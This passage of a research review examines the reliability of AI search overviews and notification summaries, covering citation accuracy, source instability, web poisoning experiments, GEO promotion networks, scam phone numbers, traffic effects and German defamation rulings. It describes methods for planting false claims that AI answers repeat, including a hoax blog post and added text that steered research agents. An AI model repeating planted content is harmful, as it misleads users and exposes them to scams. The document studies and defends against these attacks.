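Google describes the sources of its overviews as "top web results", but 29.8% of the websites that overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same search. Many of them may have come from extra searches that Google's system runs in the background. These websites scored slightly better on average than the rest, but a user who checks an overview against the ordinary results below it may not find the page that an answer came from.

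Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sources hardly predicted whether they supported the answer's claims, so a model can misreport a government website about as easily as a blog.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found much the same with ten models from five companies. They took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had a model grade 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of citations, the sentence misrepresented the cited page or had no basis in it. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misreported its sources in 42.3% of citations. One of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models cited unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misreported its sources less often (12.3%).

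They also counted pages whose purpose clashed with the question, such as an advertisement cited for a plain fact, which made up 5.1%. If the three problems had nothing to do with each other, the share of citations with all three would be

0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.0042

or 0.42%, and that is the share the researchers found. A company that improves its choice of sources therefore can't count on getting more faithful answers as a result.

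The chatbots' 30.6% is about three times the rate for overviews, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Seo and colleagues compared each sentence with only the page linked to it, while Xu's team accepted support from any page the overview cited. The Stack Exchange questions also called for expert knowledge, and the researchers could read only 58% of the cited pages.

An answer that accurately reports a page from a respectable website can still mislead readers by leaving out who wrote the page. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a review by someone paid to promote it. The page supports the recommendation, so the answer would pass a check like Xu's, but readers would mistake it for independent advice. The researchers propose recording four things for each source: whether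 it has a relevant connection to the product, whether the answer adopts its claim, whether the connection matters and whether the answer discloses it. They have tested the method only on invented records, so nobody knows how common such omissions are.

### The same search, different sources

Checking an answer is harder if its sources keep changing. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 searches twice at the same moment, with the same device type and location, and compared the lists of sources. They divided the number of pages on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten with eight pages in common would score 8/12, or 0.67. Overviews scored 0.66 and ordinary results 0.78, or about nine shared pages in ten. Google's Gemini chatbot model scored 0.46, or about six shared pages in ten.

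The researchers then made small changes to 200 searches, such as "what's" for "what is", "U.S." for "United States" or an added question mark. They compared the sources returned before and after using a similarity score that gives more weight to sources near the top of the list. Overviews had scored 0.69 between identical runs and scored 0.49 after the changes. Ordinary results fell less, from 0.86 to 0.74. Gemini's score barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.50, but its sources had already been inconsistent between identical runs. When an overview's sources changed more, its wording usually did too.

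Xu and colleagues compared the AI overviews for searches that trended on more than one date and produced an overview each time. From one date to the next, only 0.06% of the overviews had identical text, and 0.24% cited an identical set of pages. Some of that change is desirable, since these were news topics and an overview should keep up with events.

Changes in the cited sources don't necessarily make the answers worse, and they have little effect on an average over thousands of overviews, but they matter more for individual answers. Someone who repeats a search to check a surprising claim may get different text with different links, and a journalist who reports a bad overview may be unable to reproduce it.

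### Sources that AI wrote

Some of the pages that AI answers cite are themselves written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of these as AI-written. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. The study did not cover AI Overviews.

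The true share of AI-written pages may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. People may have written some of those articles, so the miss rate is uncertain. If the miss rate were right and false alarms were as rare as the first test suggests, about 23% of the readable pages would be AI-written.

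An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the pages Pangram flagged were in PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical research, where scientists may have used AI to polish their own work. Others had less research behind them, including 28 from Factually, a website that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and warns on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." If a chatbot repeats an error from a page like that and links to it, the page does support the answer, and a reader who follows the link will find the same error. The reader may not learn that AI wrote the page, since Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a notice saying so and found none.

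## Can outsiders plant false statements in AI answers?

Outsiders can get a false statement into AI answers by publishing it where a search will find it. This is easiest when few other pages address the question, because the search then returns whatever exists and the model bases its answer on that. Google tries not to show overviews for these gaps, which are called data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots.

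Spammers manipulated search engines long before AI answers existed, but they had to bring readers to a web page, where anyone could see that a company was praising itself. An AI answer restates the company's claim in its own words. *GEO-Flag* (2026) points out that an AI answer also shows less of the competing sources than a list of results does. The planted text only has to look like evidence, and it doesn't need to contain instructions for the model, as a prompt injection hidden in an email does.

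### One invented blog post

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the article took 20 minutes to write and that less than 24 hours later ChatGPT, the Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating it, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so he added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

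Germain tested a topic on which AI answers were unusually easy to manipulate. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes the topic's Google search trend as a flat line, and he had no serious pages to compete with. His experiment shows that one person can change the answer to an obscure question, but not that a blog post could do the same for a question that thousands of pages already cover. He repeated his questions and had other people try them, but the article gives no success rate.

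Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published an article ranking herself first, but she failed to take the title. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested that more pages mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article exposing it as false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make it easier for a search to find.

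Some false answers persisted after the story was published. On 24 February, The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for another of Germain's hoaxes, about traffic police who hula-hoop, and an overview presented it as fact. A reader's comment under Schneier's security-blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a Grok answer that correctly called the hot-dog article "deliberately fake". One comment is weak evidence, and the press had explained the hoax by then, so Grok may have found better pages.

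### Tests on live systems

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how often planting works on ten live AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine public platforms that such services often cite. The articles covered a concept and a product that the researchers had invented, and an opinion on a widely discussed subject. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers that they could recognise in an answer. They then questioned every service daily for a week.

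| Topic | Services that cited a planted article | Answers citing one, from the first citation on | Answers repeating a planted detail, from the first citation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a widely discussed subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These percentages make planting look more effective than it was, because they leave out the services that never cited a planted article and the days before the other services first cited one. Of all 1,004 answers collected that week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The services also differed widely. Once Perplexity had found the articles on the invented concept, it cited them in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated a planted detail. Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, repeated a planted detail in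 65.7% of its answers.

The weak result for the opinion topic suggests that existing coverage offers some protection. But the invented product had no earlier coverage either, and only three services cited it. The questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, so pages about real products may have displaced it. The researchers did not separate the effect of existing coverage from the effect of the type of question.

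The choice of website also mattered. For each of five obscure topics, the researchers put one article on a site that AI services often cite and a matching article on one they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site always got into an answer sooner. In the most extreme case, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week, so Germain's quick success with a personal website may not be typical. The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing some of them when the test ended four days later.

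Even a well-covered topic can be vulnerable if an outsider adds text to a page that searches already return. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches to write a long report. For related questions, these agents kept finding the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. The researchers altered the text of pages on its way to the agent and left the live web untouched. In one example, one added sentence led an agent to recommend an invented restaurant when asked about Mexican food near Austin, Texas, a question with plenty of honest answers online. When a search returned the altered text, as few as 13 added words got the invented name into 38–51% of reports. The tested agents were open research systems, and the team could not run the same test on OpenAI's or Google's research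 agents without planting text on the real web.

False claims can also reach AI answers without a successful campaign to put them there. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots were repeating claims from a network of Kremlin-linked websites, and suggested that Russia was flooding the web to make this happen. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested this with 13 prompts on four chatbots and found little evidence for it. They concluded that chatbots cited such sites because better sources were missing. The study is small, but if its explanation is correct, publishing reliable pages on neglected topics would help more than trying to find manipulators.

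### When marketing becomes deception

Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for writing pages so that they appear in AI answers. The name comes from a paper that Pranjal Aggarwal and co-authors released in November 2023. Zhang and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a page appears in an AI answer. A manufacturer that publishes real test results for this purpose also helps its customers, but invented results might work just as well.

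Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, built a website for 80 fictional brands and used five GEO methods to rewrite each brand's product description and reviews. The six versions of each product, including the original, had identical specifications and almost identical prices. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok received links to all six and ranked them. The version rewritten with CORE, the most successful method, ranked first for 66–76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

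An automated check flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions for numbers that the product's specifications contradicted or didn't support. These included all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics. A model told to add statistics to a page that has few will apparently make them up. The other four methods, including CORE, produced only six flagged descriptions in total, so winning didn't depend on false numbers. The check didn't cover other kinds of false claim. The services also received the links directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search would have found the pages.

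Publishers can also deceive readers by hiding who paid for a page. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company on Chinese content platforms. They then looked for other accounts promoting the same brands as the accounts that posted the articles, and identified a network of 3,755. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. On Bilibili, one of the three platforms, the typical account had nine followers, so the network must have relied on search engines and AI assistants to find its articles.

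The researchers asked nine Chinese and American assistants the kind of shopping questions that these articles target. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages the assistants cited came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known network accounts, while the higher includes any page that names the brand in question, even a genuine review. By the lower count, the network supplied 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's assistant Wenxin, about 2% of those cited by AI Overviews and none of those cited by ChatGPT.

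In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. This doesn't prove that the articles caused the clients to be named. Some clients also had genuine coverage, and clients that published more articles didn't appear in more answers. For one client, a bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles, and many of the articles called it the "king" of a supposed hierarchy of makers. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. AI Overviews named an established rival as "king" and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

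Such services can be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote a fictitious research technique. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao had cited one and repeated its made-up details. A single purchase doesn't show how often these services succeed.

### Scams

In August 2026, US authorities arrested two men on charges of wire fraud and conspiracy (KTVU, *Man accused of posing as San Francisco 49er to scam women*, 2026). The FBI alleges that one of them posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and that the pair took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. A court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) alleges that some of the women became suspicious and looked up the supposed player, but because of his false social media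 profiles, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he really played for the team. He also reportedly posted screenshots of an AI Overview that described him as a 49ers receiver.

These are allegations, not a court's findings. The $1.3 million is the alleged loss from the whole scheme, which began on dating apps, so it doesn't measure the harm that AI answers caused. The quoted passage also doesn't establish that the man intended to influence AI. The false answers may have been a by-product of profiles he created to fool people directly.

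Three Israeli security researchers describe a more deliberate scheme in Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Scammers post fake customer service numbers for airlines, travel companies and banks across the web, including on government and university sites. Someone who asks an AI assistant how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official fee. The researchers' own detection system has found attacks imitating 374 brands. This figure doesn't measure how many AI answers contained a fake number or how many people lost money.

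Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that rewards people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. But that variation means a fake number can reach some users even if OpenAI's staff never see it.

### Do the defences work?

Google told Germain that the ranking systems behind its AI answers keep results "99% spam-free". Even if that is correct on average, the spam rate could be much higher for the obscure questions whose answers outsiders can manipulate most easily. OpenAI replied that it takes steps to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools.

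In May 2026, Google stated in its spam policies that they cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, which PPC Land (2026) describes as a clarification of existing rules. According to Gizmodo, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, and offending sites may fall in the rankings or disappear from them. *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reports that in October the company extended its guidelines to a new category of spam in user-generated content. Asked that month about tactics such as self-promoting lists, Google's John Mueller said the systems would eventually catch up with them, according to *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026).

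There are signs that they have begun to. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from Ray, the search marketer who gave Germain the idea for his experiment. AI Overviews' citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first fell by 38%, and 83% of the AI answers that cited such lists didn't mention the company. But most of the citations remain, and the fall alone doesn't show that Google's policy caused it.

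Academic tests of defences have been less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tried blocking user-generated pages, filtering the text that an agent receives and checking its finished reports. Blocking stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and the other two did not reliably detect planted text. *GEO-Flag* tested a simple vocabulary-based detector of optimised pages. The rate at which it wrongly flagged unoptimised pages differed by 56 percentage points between those written by AI and those written by people. A search engine that relied on it would therefore often be reacting to who wrote a page rather than to an attempt at manipulation. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes having the model judge each source's reliability before it writes, and use suspicious sources only as a fallback.

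Checking an answer against its citations can't expose a planted page, so Tang and colleagues recommend examining the accounts behind the pages for signs of coordination, such as copied titles and bursts of posts about the same client. Their rule for spotting network accounts had a precision and a recall of 92.3% in a hand-checked sample from Bilibili, but they did not test it as a filter inside an AI assistant. Judging articles by their format is less promising because the network can change format. Ranked lists made up 50% of its promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025, but only 18% in September 2026. The number of accounts posting each month did not fall after March 2026, when a consumer programme on Chinese national television showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product.

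## What do AI answers change for readers, publishers and the people they describe?

The best evidence on the effects of AI answers concerns visits to other websites, because researchers can count clicks. They know less about how the answers change what readers believe. Much of the evidence about people falsely accused in AI answers comes from court cases.

### Do people still visit other websites?

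*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 participants chosen at random, the extension also hid every AI overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

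On searches that triggered an overview, showing it cut visits to other websites by 39.8%, according to the updated results that Agarwal (2026) presented in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. It also increased zero-click searches, in which the user follows no link to another website, by 34.5%. Neither figure counts clicks on ads, which did not change measurably. The April draft put the fall in visits at 38% and gives this breakdown:

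| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per search, when Google had an overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Visits per search, when it had none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches, when Google had an overview to show | 72% | 54% |
| Zero-click searches, when it had none | 50% | 47% |

Random assignment also controls for differences between searches. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not need a website even when no overview appears, so comparing searches with and without overviews could wrongly attribute the missing click to the overview. The two groups in the experiment behaved almost identically when Google had no overview to show, which suggests that the extension didn't change how people searched.

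Simply comparing searches with and without an overview would have given a result close to the experiment's. Among participants who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview led to 40% fewer visits than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). This lends some support to the Pew Research Center's findings, which came from the same kind of comparison, using browsing data from March 2025. People in Pew's data clicked ordinary results about half as often when an AI summary appeared. PPC Land reports that Google criticized Pew's study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The experiment leaves little doubt that overviews reduce clicks, but the size of the reduction may still depend on which searches a study includes.

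Nearly all of the reduction in visits came from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Hiding these raised visits by 88%, while hiding overviews lower down made no difference. But Google chose the positions, so searches with an overview at the top may have differed from the rest in other ways. The reduction was larger among people over 37 and among those comfortable with AI tools.

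Overviews appeared on only about two in five searches, so their effect across all searches was smaller. Showing them lowered visits from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, or by about 19%. Participants who stayed for the full two weeks made about 98 searches each, and those who saw overviews made 7.6 fewer visits on the searches that triggered an overview.

The experiment can't show what happens on phones, in other countries or over a longer period. Its participants had signed up for paid research and passed a check that they browsed the web regularly, so they may have known the web better than most users.

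Wikipedia provides a longer record, though without random assignment. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles. From May to December 2024, the average English article received 84.3% of its earlier search traffic and the average German one 89.2%. Overviews can't explain much of the German decline, so the researchers counted only the difference between the two:

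0.843 / 0.892 ≈ 0.945

English articles therefore received about 5.5% less search traffic than they would have if they had followed the German trend. The same comparison with French articles gave a loss of 4.8%. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of their paper estimated a loss of about 15%, the figure Xu and colleagues cite.

The 5% fall averages over searches with and without overviews, and only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, which may help explain why it is much smaller than 39.8%. It is also less certain than the 39.8% figure, because it assumes that traffic in the two languages would otherwise have moved together. The finding holds if they drifted apart by up to about 40% of their largest change relative to each other before May 2024, but it might not hold if they drifted further. A comparison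 with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, but it covered a shorter period and a less similar audience.

### What do publishers lose?

Fewer visits mean less money for websites that sell advertising. Xu and colleagues found ads on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited. Google can still earn money from the same searches because its own ads can appear beside an overview. In the experiment, overviews didn't measurably reduce clicks on those ads. But participants clicked ads only about twice per hundred searches with an overview, so the study could have missed a small change.

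Wikipedia carries no ads, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan roughly estimated what it would lose if it did. At about $9 to $31 per thousand page views, 100 million lost visits would cost it $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month. Actual losses depend on how much a publisher relies on Google. Xu and colleagues cite a trade survey in which the median publisher got 10% fewer visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Such a survey can't separate the effect of AI overviews from other causes.

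Earlier services that collected links seem to have helped publishers. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, for example, traffic to Spanish publishers fell. An AI overview also contains links, but it can remove the reason to follow them. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that links inside overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. Some sites may still benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more commenting on Reddit after exposure to overviews, perhaps because overviews link to Reddit more prominently than ordinary results do.

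Britain's competition regulator has proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring back many readers, because an overview based on other websites could still appear above the results. Licensing payments could replace some advertising revenue, but publishers would still lose chances to win subscribers and learn about their audience. Small publishers would also have little power to negotiate.

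American publishers have had little success in court. On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust suits by Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety* (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). They had argued that Google used its power in search to obtain content for its AI products without paying. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that the claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement with Google. The ruling doesn't contradict the click data, because Overviews can reduce a publisher's traffic without breaking antitrust law. In December 2025, the European Commission opened its own antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content.

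### What do readers gain?

Readers may lose nothing by not clicking. Someone who wants a museum's opening hours gains little from visiting its website if the overview is right. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say overviews may save time, make information easier to reach and lead the people who do click to more relevant pages, but their traffic data can't measure any of these benefits.

When Agarwal and Sen surveyed participants at the end of the two weeks, people with and without overviews gave nearly identical ratings, around 4 out of 5, for satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. More than 95% of participants had noticed no change in their search results or weren't sure, even though half had lost every overview. People with overviews didn't search more often, either. The experiment therefore doesn't support Google's statement that overviews make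 people search more and feel more satisfied.

But the ratings could miss small time savings. Overviews reduced the average participant's website visits by about one every two days, which may be too small a change to affect anyone's opinion of Google as a whole. The ratings also don't measure how quickly people found an answer or whether it was correct.

Google also argues that overviews send publishers better visitors. Vice president Liz Reid has described these visits as "higher-quality clicks", with longer stays and a stronger intent to buy. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in engagement, PPC Land reports. Visitors spent similar amounts of time on the page whether or not they had seen an overview, and were about equally likely to return to the search results or leave within ten seconds. If overviews mainly eliminated pointless visits, the people who saw them should have been more engaged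 with the websites they did visit. None of these measures captures purchases, so they don't test Google's claim about intent to buy.

Participants whom the extension sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than people who saw Google as usual, and made about a third fewer visits to other websites per search. This comparison is less reliable because many of them dropped out or used other software to get around AI Mode. The people who most disliked AI Mode probably left, so the true difference in satisfaction may be larger. But people who choose to use AI Mode may like it better than these participants, who had no choice.

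### Do people believe what they read?

People who visit fewer websites have fewer chances to notice a mistake in an overview. More than half of the overviews in the audit by Xu and colleagues contained an unsupported claim, but a reader can discover that only by looking at another source. In the updated results of the click experiment, 73% of searches that showed an overview ended without a visit to another website, compared with 54% when the extension hid the overview. Readers who do visit a website may not check the claim, or the page may contain the same error. Readers can sometimes spot a contradiction without leaving the search page, by reading the short extracts below the overview.

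*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a summary can change opinions. In April 2025 the researchers showed 2,004 American adults an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. About four in five participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of these results. The researchers had told the model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, and the summary added no information to the page.

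The participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Those who saw a summary of the benefits rated it 0.38 points more favourably than those who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary (d = 0.25 and 0.27). At that size, a random person who saw the benefits summary would view the product or practice more favourably than a random person who saw no summary about 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected with no effect. The effect is small for any one person, but people who saw opposite summaries of the same results differed by almost 0.8 points on average.

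Summaries of harms also made people less willing to consume the product (d = 0.21) and shifted their views on regulating it (d = 0.23). Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either, but they changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes.

The experiment shows that a one-sided summary can sway people even when the opposing evidence is on the same page. But the participants saw a static page, whereas real users can follow links or search again, and a real overview may cover both sides. The participants answered questions immediately afterwards, so the study can't show whether the change lasted. The researchers recommend considering clearer labels, but they didn't test whether warnings would weaken the effect, whether reputable sources would change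 it or whether people could recognise a false summary.

These experiments don't measure harm in everyday use. Agarwal and Sen followed real searches but didn't test what people learned from them, while the experiment on attitudes used artificial searches. Xu and colleagues also say their audit can't show whether errors spread into people's beliefs. Experts warned that the overviews on liver tests could lead patients to delay care, which is plausible, but their warning isn't evidence of how many did. Researchers could learn more by hiding overviews from half of users and later quizzing everyone on the subjects they had searched for.

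### When an AI answer makes false accusations

A false AI answer can harm people who have never used the product. Lawsuits show that this happens, but not how often, because most people never see what comes up when others search for their name.

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's name and the German word for "scam". Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. Another overview six days later made similar accusations. Between them, the overviews linked the publisher to unrelated firms accused of trapping people in subscriptions, and included headings such as "Typical Scams". The first source that both cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher, according to PPC Land.

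On 2 February the publisher's lawyer complained by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred the lawyer to an online form. The lawyer submitted the complaint again through the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. The publisher and its parent company went to court, and on 28 May the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (case 26 O 869/26).

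German courts had long treated search engines as carriers of other people's statements, liable only if they failed to act after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI overviews. An ordinary result shows a link or an extract from someone else's page, but these overviews answered the question in new words and arranged the material under new headings. Above all, they made accusations that none of the linked pages contained. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites for statements they had never made, so protecting Google would have left the publishers without an adequate remedy.

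An earlier ruling had protected search engines partly because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich court held that this reasoning doesn't apply to AI overviews, since people can navigate the web with ordinary links. It also noted that Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied with a principle from German press law. Many people read only the front page of a newspaper and may take a complete statement there at face value, so whoever made the statement is liable even if further research would prove it false. The overviews read as complete answers and gave no sign that they might be unreliable. The court added that they would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Agarwal and Sen found that most searches with an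 overview end without a visit to another website, which fits the court's view of how people read them.

The publishers lost on some points. One disputed claim was that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers hadn't proved it false. Another disputed sentence appeared in neither overview. The court also left open whether Google is liable for a false overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained. That limits how much the ruling helps people who don't know that a false answer about them exists.

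Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews display web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google didn't explain in its statement how to tell the two apart. The injunction is a preliminary remedy, so it doesn't settle the law for other cases.

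Other German courts have reached similar conclusions about responsibility for AI output. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm based on different areas of law. The Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case because this one wasn't false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry more weight than any of these rulings.

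In July 2026, Google failed to end a US defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision requires Google to defend the case but doesn't establish that it is liable.

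## What goes wrong when a model summarises messages and notifications?

Unlike an AI overview, which appears as Google's own text, a notification summary appears under the name of whoever sent the original message. If the summary is false, readers may blame the sender for a claim the sender never made. The best-documented case is Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple launched on its phones and computers in late 2024. It groups notifications by app and summarises them with a language model that runs on the device.

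### How shortening changes the meaning

In November 2024, The New York Times sent an alert about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. Apple summarised it as "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024, *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*). The summary dropped "warrant", the only word that showed the arrest hadn't happened. "Court issues warrant for Netanyahu" is only five words long, so lack of space doesn't explain the mistake. Headlines that pair a name with "arrested" are common, and a model that favours likely wording may have produced one for that reason, but nobody outside Apple can check this.

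Omitting a short qualifier can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary in which an anti-vaccine lawyer who was helping to pick health officials became a "vaccine lawyer". A full article would probably mention the lawyer's views several times, giving a model more chances to get them right, but an alert may mention them only once.

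When a model summarises stacked notifications, it can also mix up details from separate messages. For example, a group chat might contain "Sam got the job" and "Priya is moving to Leeds". The summary "Sam got job, moving to Leeds" uses only words from the chat, but it attributes Priya's move to Sam.

Models also fill gaps with plausible guesses. In tests of book summaries, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that 95% of faithfulness errors were additions with no basis in the book, while 5% misrepresented something in it. The proportions may differ greatly for summaries of a few short messages, where dropping a word can do more damage than adding one.

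### How Apple withdrew news summaries and brought them back

On 13 December 2024, two days after Apple Intelligence launched in Britain, an iPhone displayed a summary of three BBC News alerts. The summary began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*, and continued with news from Syria and South Korea. Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The model may have confused the suspect with the victim, but heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* notes that the wording of the BBC's original alert is unclear.

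The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders then called on Apple to drop the feature. In January 2025, Apple told the BBC that it would make it clearer when text was an AI summary. That would have helped readers work out who wrote a false headline without making the summaries more accurate.

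Apple soon went further and switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in the iOS 18.3 update, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025), published on 16 January. Summaries for other apps continued, now in italics, and the settings page warned of possible errors. The feature could therefore no longer attribute false headlines to news organisations, but it could still attribute messages to friends or employers that they hadn't sent.

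Apple restored news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. It had improved them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), and users could choose whether to turn them on and could report bad ones. A warning in red read "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Apple released the feature to all users with compatible devices that autumn as part of iOS 26.

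Each news summary now had the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Summaries from other kinds of app did not have the label, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. The label addresses the BBC's complaint about its name better than the italics did, because few readers would know what italics meant. The advice to verify is less practical, since opening every original defeats the purpose of a summary.

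Users can also turn summaries off, altogether or for particular apps, as Apple explains in its Mac user guide. This gives them more control than Google Search users have over AI Overviews. The people and organisations that send the messages don't have this choice, because the recipient controls the setting.

### Has anyone measured the error rate?

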